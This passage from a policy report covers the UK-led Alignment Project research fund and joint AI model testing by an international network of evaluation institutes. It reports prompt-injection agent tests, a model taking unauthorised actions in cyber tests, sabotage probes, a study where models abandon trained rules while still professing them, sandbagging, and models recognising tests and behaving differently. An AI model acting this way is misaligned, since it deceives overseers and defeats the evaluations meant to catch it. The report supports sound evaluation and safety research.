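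This comparison makes public funding for safety research look more inadequate than it is. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power supplies, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, so it doesn't measure what companies spend on making AI more capable. Some of the same chips also run the companies' own safety research, which public totals don't include. Good safety research can also be cheap, as it is with probes, and there are too few experienced researchers to use a budget thousands of times larger.

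No programme in the table could pay for as much computing as the AI companies use. Public researchers who want to study the most capable models will have to do so on the companies' terms, unless a law gives them access.

Judging whether safety work is keeping pace would require knowing what share of researchers and computing each developer assigns to it. Governments would also need to check that share if they ever adopted the scientists' 2023 proposal that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

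## Running a joint research fund

A joint research fund lets several governments and donors pay for research through one call for proposals. The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched on 30 July 2025. A small country that joins can use Britain's reviewers and attract better applicants than it could on its own. But it gives up some control over which projects get funded, and it shares the fund with companies whose models the researchers study.

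### What the partners contribute

The fund began with just over £15 million. Its founding partners were UK AISI, ARIA and UKRI from Britain, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR from Canada, the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. In February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute, added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. Only three governments belong to the coalition, and none is in the EU or Asia.

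| Contribution | Main providers | Conditions for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Monthly payment in arrears after progress reports |
| Cloud computing | AWS, with up to £5 million in credits, and other providers | The request must suit the project's size |
| Expert help | UK AISI's researchers | Regular calls, usually monthly |
| Private investment | Venture capital funds | The company gives up a share of its ownership |

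OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Canada promised up to $1 million. The announcements do not say how much most of the other partners gave.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits typically get grants from the fund, while companies may get investment. Investment suits a start-up that wants to sell a monitoring tool, but it doesn't support research that nobody can sell, so private investors can't replace the public money.

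### From call to grant

Researchers at any university, non-profit or start-up in the world could apply. So could independent researchers, whom the fund would usually pair with an organisation that could handle the money. The lead applicant needed an employment contract for the whole length of the grant, so most doctoral students could join a team but not lead one. UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

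The selection had several steps:

1. Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short expression of interest with a rough budget.
2. UK AISI checked that they were eligible. Its researchers then judged each idea on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five.
3. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a *research sponsor*, a researcher from the institute.
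4. A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the full proposals, so that nobody could argue for a project they had helped to write. A selection board then made the funding decisions.
5. Winners signed a funding agreement and were expected to start about two weeks later. They must submit a final report when the project ends.

Under UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder can still score proposals by its own criteria and set its own terms. Applicants who fill in the same form may therefore end up with quite different contracts.

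The planned timetable allowed only a week for the initial screening. More than 800 applications arrived, so meeting that deadline would have meant judging over 110 a day. Reviewers can spot a weak proposal at that speed, but they will find it harder to recognise a good idea from a field they don't know, and the fund most wanted such ideas. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so an economist with a promising idea might never learn that the reviewers had misunderstood it.

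The timetable also set a deadline of 19 November for decisions. The government announced the awards three months later, together with the new donors. Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had publicly appealed for money after the review because about 100 applications were very promising and the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

### The numbers of the first round

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the winners came from eight countries. The overall success rate was slightly under 7.5%. Only about 13% of applications passed the first stage, but 59% of the applicants who wrote a full proposal won funding. This process is considerate to applicants because few of them spend weeks on a detailed application that fails.

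Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, which may overstate the typical cash grant. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and a few large ones can pull up the average. If ten projects received £1 million each, for example, the other 50 would average £340,000. The total may also include computing credits or investments in companies. If it includes the full £5 million in AWS credits, the average cash grant falls to about £370,000.

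Irving's appeal also suggests a lower figure. The original £15 million plus the shortfall comes to between £28 million and £32 million for about 100 projects, or roughly £300,000 each. At that average, 60 projects would cost only £18 million. The funded projects may have cost more than the rest, or some of the £27 million may not have gone into grants. A list of awards with their amounts would show which explanation is right.

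### Projects and early results

The fund supports both mathematics and experiments. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. In another project, Benjamin Van Roy will try to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

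Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will generate simulated particle physics data. Researchers usually can't tell whether a model has learned the true causes behind its training data, because nobody knows all of those causes. With simulated data, researchers know the causes exactly, so they can check whether the model has learned them.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in n requests, testers need about 3n tests without a failure, which means three million tests for a one-in-a-million failure. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, says that Jiang will apply standard statistical tools for rare events, which few people have used on language models.

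One such tool, called splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. Suppose a failure requires six steps, and a tenth of the cases that reach each step go on to the next. The overall probability is one in a million (0.1⁶), but testers can estimate each step's probability from about 1,000 cases, or 6,000 in all. Engineers already do this for nuclear reactors, but the steps towards a chatbot's failure are much less obvious.

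Few results have appeared, which is normal for projects that began within the past year. One of the first came from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which received money from the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In alignment midtraining, developers first train a model on many documents about how it should behave, then train it to act as an assistant. They hope the model will behave well in situations the later training doesn't cover.

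The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens of text about a charter of rules for these decisions. They then showed it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

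Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the difference. Midtraining was also only partly successful at teaching rules that the later examples left out, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues point out that companies may use better methods that are not public. Still, this is a useful result for a small grant because the study tests a prominent safety method on models of up to 110 billion parameters and gives developers a specific weakness to look for in their own data.

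### National or common pots

Partners in a joint fund can pay into a common pot, which goes to the best proposals regardless of where the applicants live, or keep national pots, from which each country pays only for its own researchers. The Alignment Project combines a common call for proposals with some national money. According to Davidson, Canada's contribution was specifically for Canadian research. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that its two winners received their money through CIFAR's own programme.

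Canada funded four projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. If these are Canadian dollars, each project received about £90,000, a fifth of the misleading £450,000 average. The four projects cost $660,000 in the first year, and the rest of a $1 million budget would extend only two of them.

A national pot may lower the quality of the funded research only slightly. Suppose a panel ranks 101 proposals of equal cost and the partners can afford 60. The four Canadian proposals rank 20th, 50th, 70th and 90th. A common pot would fund the top two of these. If Canada's money instead pays for all four, the proposals ranked 59th and 60th lose their places to those ranked 70th and 90th. No panel can reliably tell the 60th-best proposal from the 70th, though the 90th may well be worse. If Canada would refuse to join a common pot, the realistic alternative to a national pot is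 funding 56 projects instead of 60.

If each country's money can fund only its own researchers, a country with a large budget and few good applicants must either fund weak projects or leave money unspent, while a country with many good applicants runs out. The best compromise is probably for each country to keep most of its money for its own researchers and put about a tenth into a common reserve, which the panel can use for the best proposals that a country's own money can't cover.

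The EU's Horizon Europe is much closer to a common pot. Countries outside the EU can join by association. They pay a contribution linked to the size of their economy, and their researchers compete for grants on the same terms as those in the EU. Independent experts rank the proposals. Britain rejoined in 2024, on terms that compensate it if its researchers win much less than it pays in. Canada has joined only the part that deals with global challenges and industry.

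Association to Horizon Europe suits governments that want lasting links between laboratories, since most of its collaborative projects need partners in at least three countries. The Alignment Project funds single teams and even individuals, so it supports research across borders without requiring much cooperation between researchers. But Horizon Europe covers many fields, including batteries and cancer, and a country cannot join just to fund alignment research. A specialised fund can also act faster, because it does not have to agree on a work programme with dozens of countries.

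### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the fund, enough for about 19 projects at Irving's implied price of £300,000 each. Companies profit from AI, so it is reasonable to expect them to help pay for making it safe. But a donor may steer researchers away from questions that could embarrass it, or officials may do the same in the hope of another donation.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent teams should pursue ideas that do not fit any company's plans. It says that the money does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more of the projects it has already vetted. This is convincing for the first round, because the institute had drawn up its shortlist months before OpenAI's gift became public, and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant. In a second round, however, officials would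 know from the start which companies they hoped would pay. The rules would also let a company score proposals.

Some of the advisers have ties to donors or recipients. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists only his university post. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, also an adviser, has ties to LawZero, which received its grant from the fund.

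None of this shows that anyone behaved improperly. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, while a separate panel and board choose the winners, and it would be hard to find good advisers with no ties to the field. But in its published guidance, the fund says only that it will consider conflicts of interest, not who must withdraw from a decision or when. The fund should, at almost no cost, publish each adviser's interests and record who withdrew from which decision.

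A ban on company donations would not make the field independent of AI companies' financial success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. The industry also funds research directly through the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme run by its own body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch scheming agents. Industry money can produce useful research, but a government would struggle to present a fund run by an industry body as an independent check on that industry.

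A joint public fund can safely take company money if the company has no vote on proposals, pays for several years in advance and provides a small enough share that the fund could survive without it. The Alignment Project meets the last condition, since it would still have had £21.4 million without OpenAI's contribution. But UK AISI also depends on the same companies for early access to their models, which would be much harder to replace than a donation.

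### Publication and ownership

Recipients own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it. The fund can pass this licence on to others. This suits safeguards, because they do the most good if every developer adopts them.

The fund decides case by case whether to restrict publication, and warns that investors may have commercial concerns. Open publication lets other scientists find mistakes and gives young researchers work to show their next employer. A few results, such as a reliable way to make a model ignore its safeguards, could do harm if published before developers had fixed the problem. The fund should make publication the default and agree on any exceptions before a project begins, because the best researchers may not apply again if they learn only at the end that they can't publish.

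### Grants or in-house research

A government can also hire researchers itself. In-house teams are best for work that needs confidential access or a quick response. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. When asked to tell such tests from records of real use, the models did little better than chance. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during UK AISI's own cyber tests in July. An outside group could hardly have done this without the institute's internal records.

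Grants are better at reaching people who would never join a government laboratory, such as particle physicists with permanent university posts. They also spread risk over many ideas. But a grant programme needs in-house experts to choose projects and help the winners, so a government that cuts its own research team to pay for more grants may end up with worse grants.

### The second round that did not open

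When the government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect a second round. By mid-August, UK AISI had said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

One possible explanation is a shortage of staff. In June, researchers from the institute's Alignment Team, which had run the fund, left to start a non-profit called Resolution, with Irving among the founders. It soon raised $160 million (about £120 million) from Coefficient Giving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Another possible explanation is a lack of money. The fund's website says that the first round awarded over £27 million, which was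 the whole fund, so a second round would have needed new contributions. Both explanations could be true, but neither is confirmed.

Losing a funding round matters more for a joint fund than for a national one, because partners and applicants abroad have planned around it. The fund had invited rejected applicants to revise their proposals for future rounds, so more than 700 people had reason to wait for the next one. Horizon Europe avoids this problem with a seven-year budget and permanent staff. A smaller fund could get much of the same benefit if its partners committed money for two rounds at the start and a second institute, perhaps Canada's or Australia's, trained staff to run the competition if the British team left.

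## Testing the same models in several countries

Joint tests of AI models cost less than a joint research fund, because each institute can use the staff it already has, but they require closer agreement on details. If the United Kingdom reports that a model completes half of the hacking tasks it was given and Japan reports a third, the two governments can't tell which figure to act on until they know how each institute ran the test. The main forum for agreeing on these details is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

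### From safety to measurement

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research on the risks of advanced AI, joint tests, shared ways of interpreting results, and help for countries with less expertise. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated images and other synthetic content, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

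At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and repeats the government's argument that trust leads to adoption. The new name omits the word "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

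The aims became narrower. In 2024 the institutes wanted to help governments understand AI's risks and to suggest solutions, whereas the new name refers only to measuring what AI systems can do. The tests changed less, because even the first joint exercise was about methods. Narrower aims may also have held the group together. Governments can agree on how to count a model's successes without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and the United States had already removed "Safety" from its institute's name.

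In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement. It also wants the work to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Every member presumably pursues its own interests, so this need not bias the science. American influence is already visible in the Network's guidance, which refers readers to a NIST draft for many details. That does no harm as long as other members can check the methods. The risk of bias is greater when institutes test a particular company's model, because a government may prefer the method that makes its own companies look good.

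### The pilot and the multilingual test

The institutes ran three joint exercises in the Network's first year. The third had two parts with different leaders.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025, leaks and fraud | July 2025, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models as agents, two more as judges | Two unnamed open-weight models |
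| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one test | Ten | Nine | No comparison of languages |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 per language | 119 hacking puzzles |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia in one language each | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU, Australia |
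| What other members did | Discussed the results | Translated prompts, graded answers | Wrote and translated tasks, graded answers | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis |

The pilot was meant only to check whether three institutes would get the same score, so it could use old public tests that were too easy to separate good models from very good ones. At first their scores differed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight.

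The teams then exchanged code and read each other's records, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the code that extracted the final answer from the text. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An official who had seen only the first three numbers might have concluded that the model was worse in Singapore.

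The gap was larger on a reading test called SQuAD2.0, this time because the teams had deliberately chosen different methods. The test includes questions that the given text doesn't answer, to see whether a model will make something up. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team gave it detailed instructions and let it reason before answering, and 73.3 when the British team gave it basic instructions and no examples. Both scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one is closer to what a user gets without much effort.

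The February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but it does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Privacy was a surprising exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

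A third model also graded every answer. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than about 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grading model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The tested model advised caution and explained what the test would need. The grading model accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

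A less obvious problem was that a well-translated test could still measure the wrong thing. A Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers according to Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A prompt about *The Waste Land*, meant to tempt the model into violating copyright, was therefore a request for something legal. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) extends the point to weapons and hacking, where the same answer may be harmless in one country and dangerous in another because infrastructure and criminals differ.

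### Agents that handle private data and money

In July 2025 the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. An agent test has to cover the agent's steps as well as its final answer, and each step may involve a tool such as email or a bank transfer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts of the exercise in detail. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud. The tools in that part only simulated their effects, so no agent could send real money or email.

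Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or the user's money. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting several tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright. To pass an innocent task, it had to do the job without causing harm or, if the request was unclear, ask the user a question.

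Model A, the larger of the two agents, passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, an open-weight model, passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In February, the best scores for a single kind of harm had reached about 99%. Agents are probably harder to keep safe than chatbots, but these figures exaggerate the difference, because the models and tasks had changed and because an agent could fail a task through lack of skill, even if it did nothing unsafe. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

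Lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. Model B did about 8 points better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results suspected that the agent couldn't carry out the hidden instructions in Farsi, since it also failed much more often to use its tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. This may be the exercise's most useful finding for a government whose language has few speakers online, because a good score for this year's model might not hold for the next one, even if the developer doesn't change its safeguards.

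Automated judges did worse than in February. One disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one case an agent received an order to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as innocent. The judges were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name.

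France and South Korea used the exercise to try variations. The French institute rewrote the judge's instructions because the original ones asked the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. South Korea's institute tested Model A at 11 levels of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, with five runs at each, and the agent's pass rate didn't change significantly. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception that the Korean team could not explain.

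### Agents that hack

UK AISI led the cybersecurity part. The agents had to solve 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from another benchmark, InterCode. To solve a puzzle, an agent breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. Each agent had ten attempts per puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The British, European and Australian teams first checked that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time.

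The choice of benchmark affected results more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67.5% of attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in about 56.5% and 8.2%. A claim that an agent "solves two thirds of hacking tasks" therefore means little unless it names the test. More elaborate prompts did not clearly improve results. When the testers removed a tool, the agents usually found a substitute, such as running Python programs from the command line, but they used far more tokens.

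A higher token limit didn't help much either. Doubling Model E's allowance to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra Cybench solutions, because the agent spent much of it repeating itself. Model E had used up its original allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts, whereas Model F tended to stop before reaching the limit.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might have worked around many of them, but any fault that makes a model look weaker should worry a government that wants to know how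 dangerous the model is.

The published report is also inconsistent. In three separate analyses, Model E did worse at higher temperatures, and its InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. But the list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both attribute the decline to Model F, probably because the names were swapped. Even with the names corrected, the difference may not come from the models themselves, because Model F ran with additional settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words. Readers could notice these problems only because the institutes had published the detailed results.

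None of the three exercises was meant to determine whether a model was safe enough to release. The models the institutes named were already public, and a joint test of an unreleased model would require its developer to give several governments access.

### How to make two results comparable

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into written guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which it completed for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guidance is for outside testers who use existing tests and grade the answers with software. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, most issues specific to agents, or the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for misuse and loss of control, so the guidance is a foundation at best. Two institutes that want to test the same agent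 would have to combine it with the lessons of July 2025, roughly as follows.

1. Agree on the purpose, the measurements and the form of the report, and write them down before testing (preregistration, as in drug trials).
2. Use the same version of the model from the same provider. Companies that host an open-weight model may compress it to save money or limit the length of its input, which can change what it does. The institutes should also record the temperature, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and whether its safeguards are on.
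3. Translate the tasks with native speakers and decide which parts of the tools to translate. In the July exercise, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version. Names have to match everywhere. One agent translated Hindi names into English and failed the task because its tool was looking for the Hindi ones.
4. Decide whether to use identical prompts or to let each team look for the best one. Identical prompts suit a comparison of ordinary performance. If the aim is to find the limit of a model's abilities, both teams should put similar effort into elicitation and record what they tried.
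5. Give the agents the same tools, token limit and internet access. A person should check that every task is solvable, and a small trial run should come before the full test. The testers should also look for loopholes, since models sometimes find the answers online or in a file that somebody left on the test machine.
6. Fix the number of attempts and how to count them.
7. Use the same grading rules and the same judge, and check the judge against people in every language.
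8. Keep complete records, publish the margin of error, and exchange the records if the results differ.

Steps 6 and 7 can affect a result more than the choice of model does. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. An institute that averages over ten attempts will report about 30%, while one that counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds will report about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The 30% figure is useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, but the 97% figure is more relevant to a hacker who needs to get in only once. In the July exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so the scoring method would have greatly affected its result.

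Suppose a model behaves safely in 40% of tasks in both Korean and Telugu, and the judge accepts every safe answer. If the judge also accepts 5% of the unsafe answers in Korean and 30% in Telugu, the measured rates are 43% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05) and 58% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30). The model would look much safer in Telugu only because the judge is worse at recognizing unsafe answers in that language. This is why the Network wants outputs graded the same way every time, but allows prompts to vary with the purpose of the test.

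Teams that adjust their prompts also need to keep some tasks hidden from themselves. Otherwise the prompt may be fitted to the tasks they adjusted it on, and the result would overstate the model's general ability. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and 20% to 30% for the final result. An institute with 200 tasks would then base its published result on only 40 to 60 of them. A small institute would often do better to adjust its prompts on fewer tasks than the Network suggests.

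UK AISI reported that in February 2026 the members listed five questions they had not agreed on: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the result could lead to harm, what to do first on a small budget, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models alone. Three institutes have since published answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform and running a light test before an expensive one. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system in realistic conditions, and Canada's discusses what information to share.

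The question about templates may be the most urgent, because the repository in the Paris Declaration depends on a standard format. A rigid template makes results easy to compare, but one designed for multiple-choice questions has no place to record an agent's tools or token limit. A template with a short required section for every test and extra pages for agents would probably satisfy most members.

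### When a difference may be chance

Even two institutes that follow every step will rarely get exactly the same number. Suppose each runs 100 tasks, drawn at random from a large collection, and one finds a success rate of 40% and the other 50%. The standard error describes how far a result typically strays from the true rate by luck alone. For a success rate p over n tasks it is √(p(1 − p)/n):

- First institute: √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points
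- Second institute: √(0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.050, or 5.0 points
- Difference between them: √(0.049² + 0.050²) = 0.070, or 7.0 points

The gap of 10 points is about 1.4 standard errors (10 ÷ 7.0). If the true rates were equal, luck would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which luck would produce only 5% of the time, so these results don't show that the institutes are measuring different things or that they agree.

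If the gap stayed at exactly 10 points, about 190 tasks each would bring it to 1.96 standard errors (1.96² × 0.49 / 0.10², where 0.49 is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50). But the measured gap will vary too, so with 190 tasks each the institutes would have only an even chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. To have an 80% chance, they need about 385 each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385

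Here 0.84 is the statistical allowance for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference of 5 points, they would need about four times as many tasks, or 1,500 each, and few agent tests are that large.

Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and 70% of the time on the other half, for an average of 40%. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with one attempt per task, 3.5 with five and 3.2 with ten, and it never falls below 3.0 however many attempts the institute runs. Extra attempts average out the chance variation within each task, but not the variation that comes from which tasks the institute chose. In the July exercise, certainty also improved little after the fifth attempt.

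The institutes could save money by running the same 100 tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the model succeeds at both institutes on 35 tasks, fails at both on 45, succeeds only at the first on five, and succeeds only at the second on 15. The totals are still 40 and 50, but the 80 tasks with matching results no longer add noise. If the other 20 were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to five would occur only about 4% of the time. The same totals that looked like chance now point to a real difference, and the institutes can look for its cause in the records of those 20 tasks. Because both tested the same model, the cause is most likely in the set-up.

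By this standard, many of the differences in the joint exercises are uncertain. In July 2025 Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, this gap is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets are treated as independent. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so a task-by-task comparison could be more decisive. Each result also came from a single run. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact percentages.

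### Models that recognise a test

Every evaluation assumes that a model's behaviour in the test is representative of its behaviour in use. If the model behaves differently because it is being tested, running more tasks can't correct the result. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of ordinary situations, but recognises three quarters of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will measure a rate of 5% (0.20 × 0.25). Running 10,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.2 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be a quarter of the true one.

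Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, can lead a developer to release the model with safeguards that are too weak. It may not be possible to tell from a test score whether a failure was deliberate.

Repeating an AI test in a second country is less likely to catch mistakes than repeating a physics experiment in a second laboratory, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If institutes in Britain and South Korea use the same tasks, simulated tools and software, a model can recognise both tests by the same signs, giving results that agree but are both wrong. If the institutes use different set-ups, the model may recognise only one test, and the institutes could spend weeks looking for a mistake in their code to explain why their results differ. Either problem also makes repeated tests less useful for checking whether a partner did its work properly.

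The bias can go in either direction, so testers can't correct their results by simply subtracting a few points. In the July exercise, one agent was told to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The graders noticed at least two cases of this kind for Model A in English and five for Model B. An agent that treats its task as a simulation may do things that it would refuse to do for a real user, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

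The Network advises testers to report whenever a model mentions that it is in a test. These reports are useful, but they miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often this happens. More realistic tests help, as UK AISI's simulated research jobs showed, but they are expensive to build, and a model may learn to recognise them if they appear in its training data.

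Institutes need common tasks to compare their results, but the more widely they share the tasks, the more likely a developer is to train a model on them, even by accident. A reasonable compromise is for each institute to keep perhaps a fifth of its tasks private and match them in difficulty to the shared ones. A model that does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones may have seen them before, and one that behaves much more safely on them may have recognised them.

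## Deciding what to share with allies and with rivals

An institute that keeps some of its test tasks private is withholding information from its partners, even if only to protect the test. Deciding what to share is more serious when a partner could use a result to build a weapon or to overtake the country that paid for the research.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of working with a rival in four areas of research. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio but nobody with an employer in China, so their ratings reflect a Western view of the problem.

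### Four areas, four risks

The areas are ones where cooperation has begun or where experts have called for it:

- *Verification mechanisms* are technical procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it.
- *Protocols* are written procedures and best practices, for instance a common definition of an AI incident.
- *Infrastructure* means the tools and machines for safety research, from testing software to a shared computing cluster.
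- *Evaluations* include the design of benchmarks as well as joint tests of models.

Cooperation risks making AI more capable everywhere and, separately, helping a rival catch up. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China. If the two countries jointly develop a training method that saves each of them three months, the lead is still 12 months, but both reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If the United States already uses the method and explains it to China, only China saves time, and the lead falls to nine months.

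Cooperation can also expose secrets outside AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it can give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will use. Bucknall and colleagues rate each area on all four risks.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival in particular | Exposure of other secrets | Openings for harmful action |
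|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

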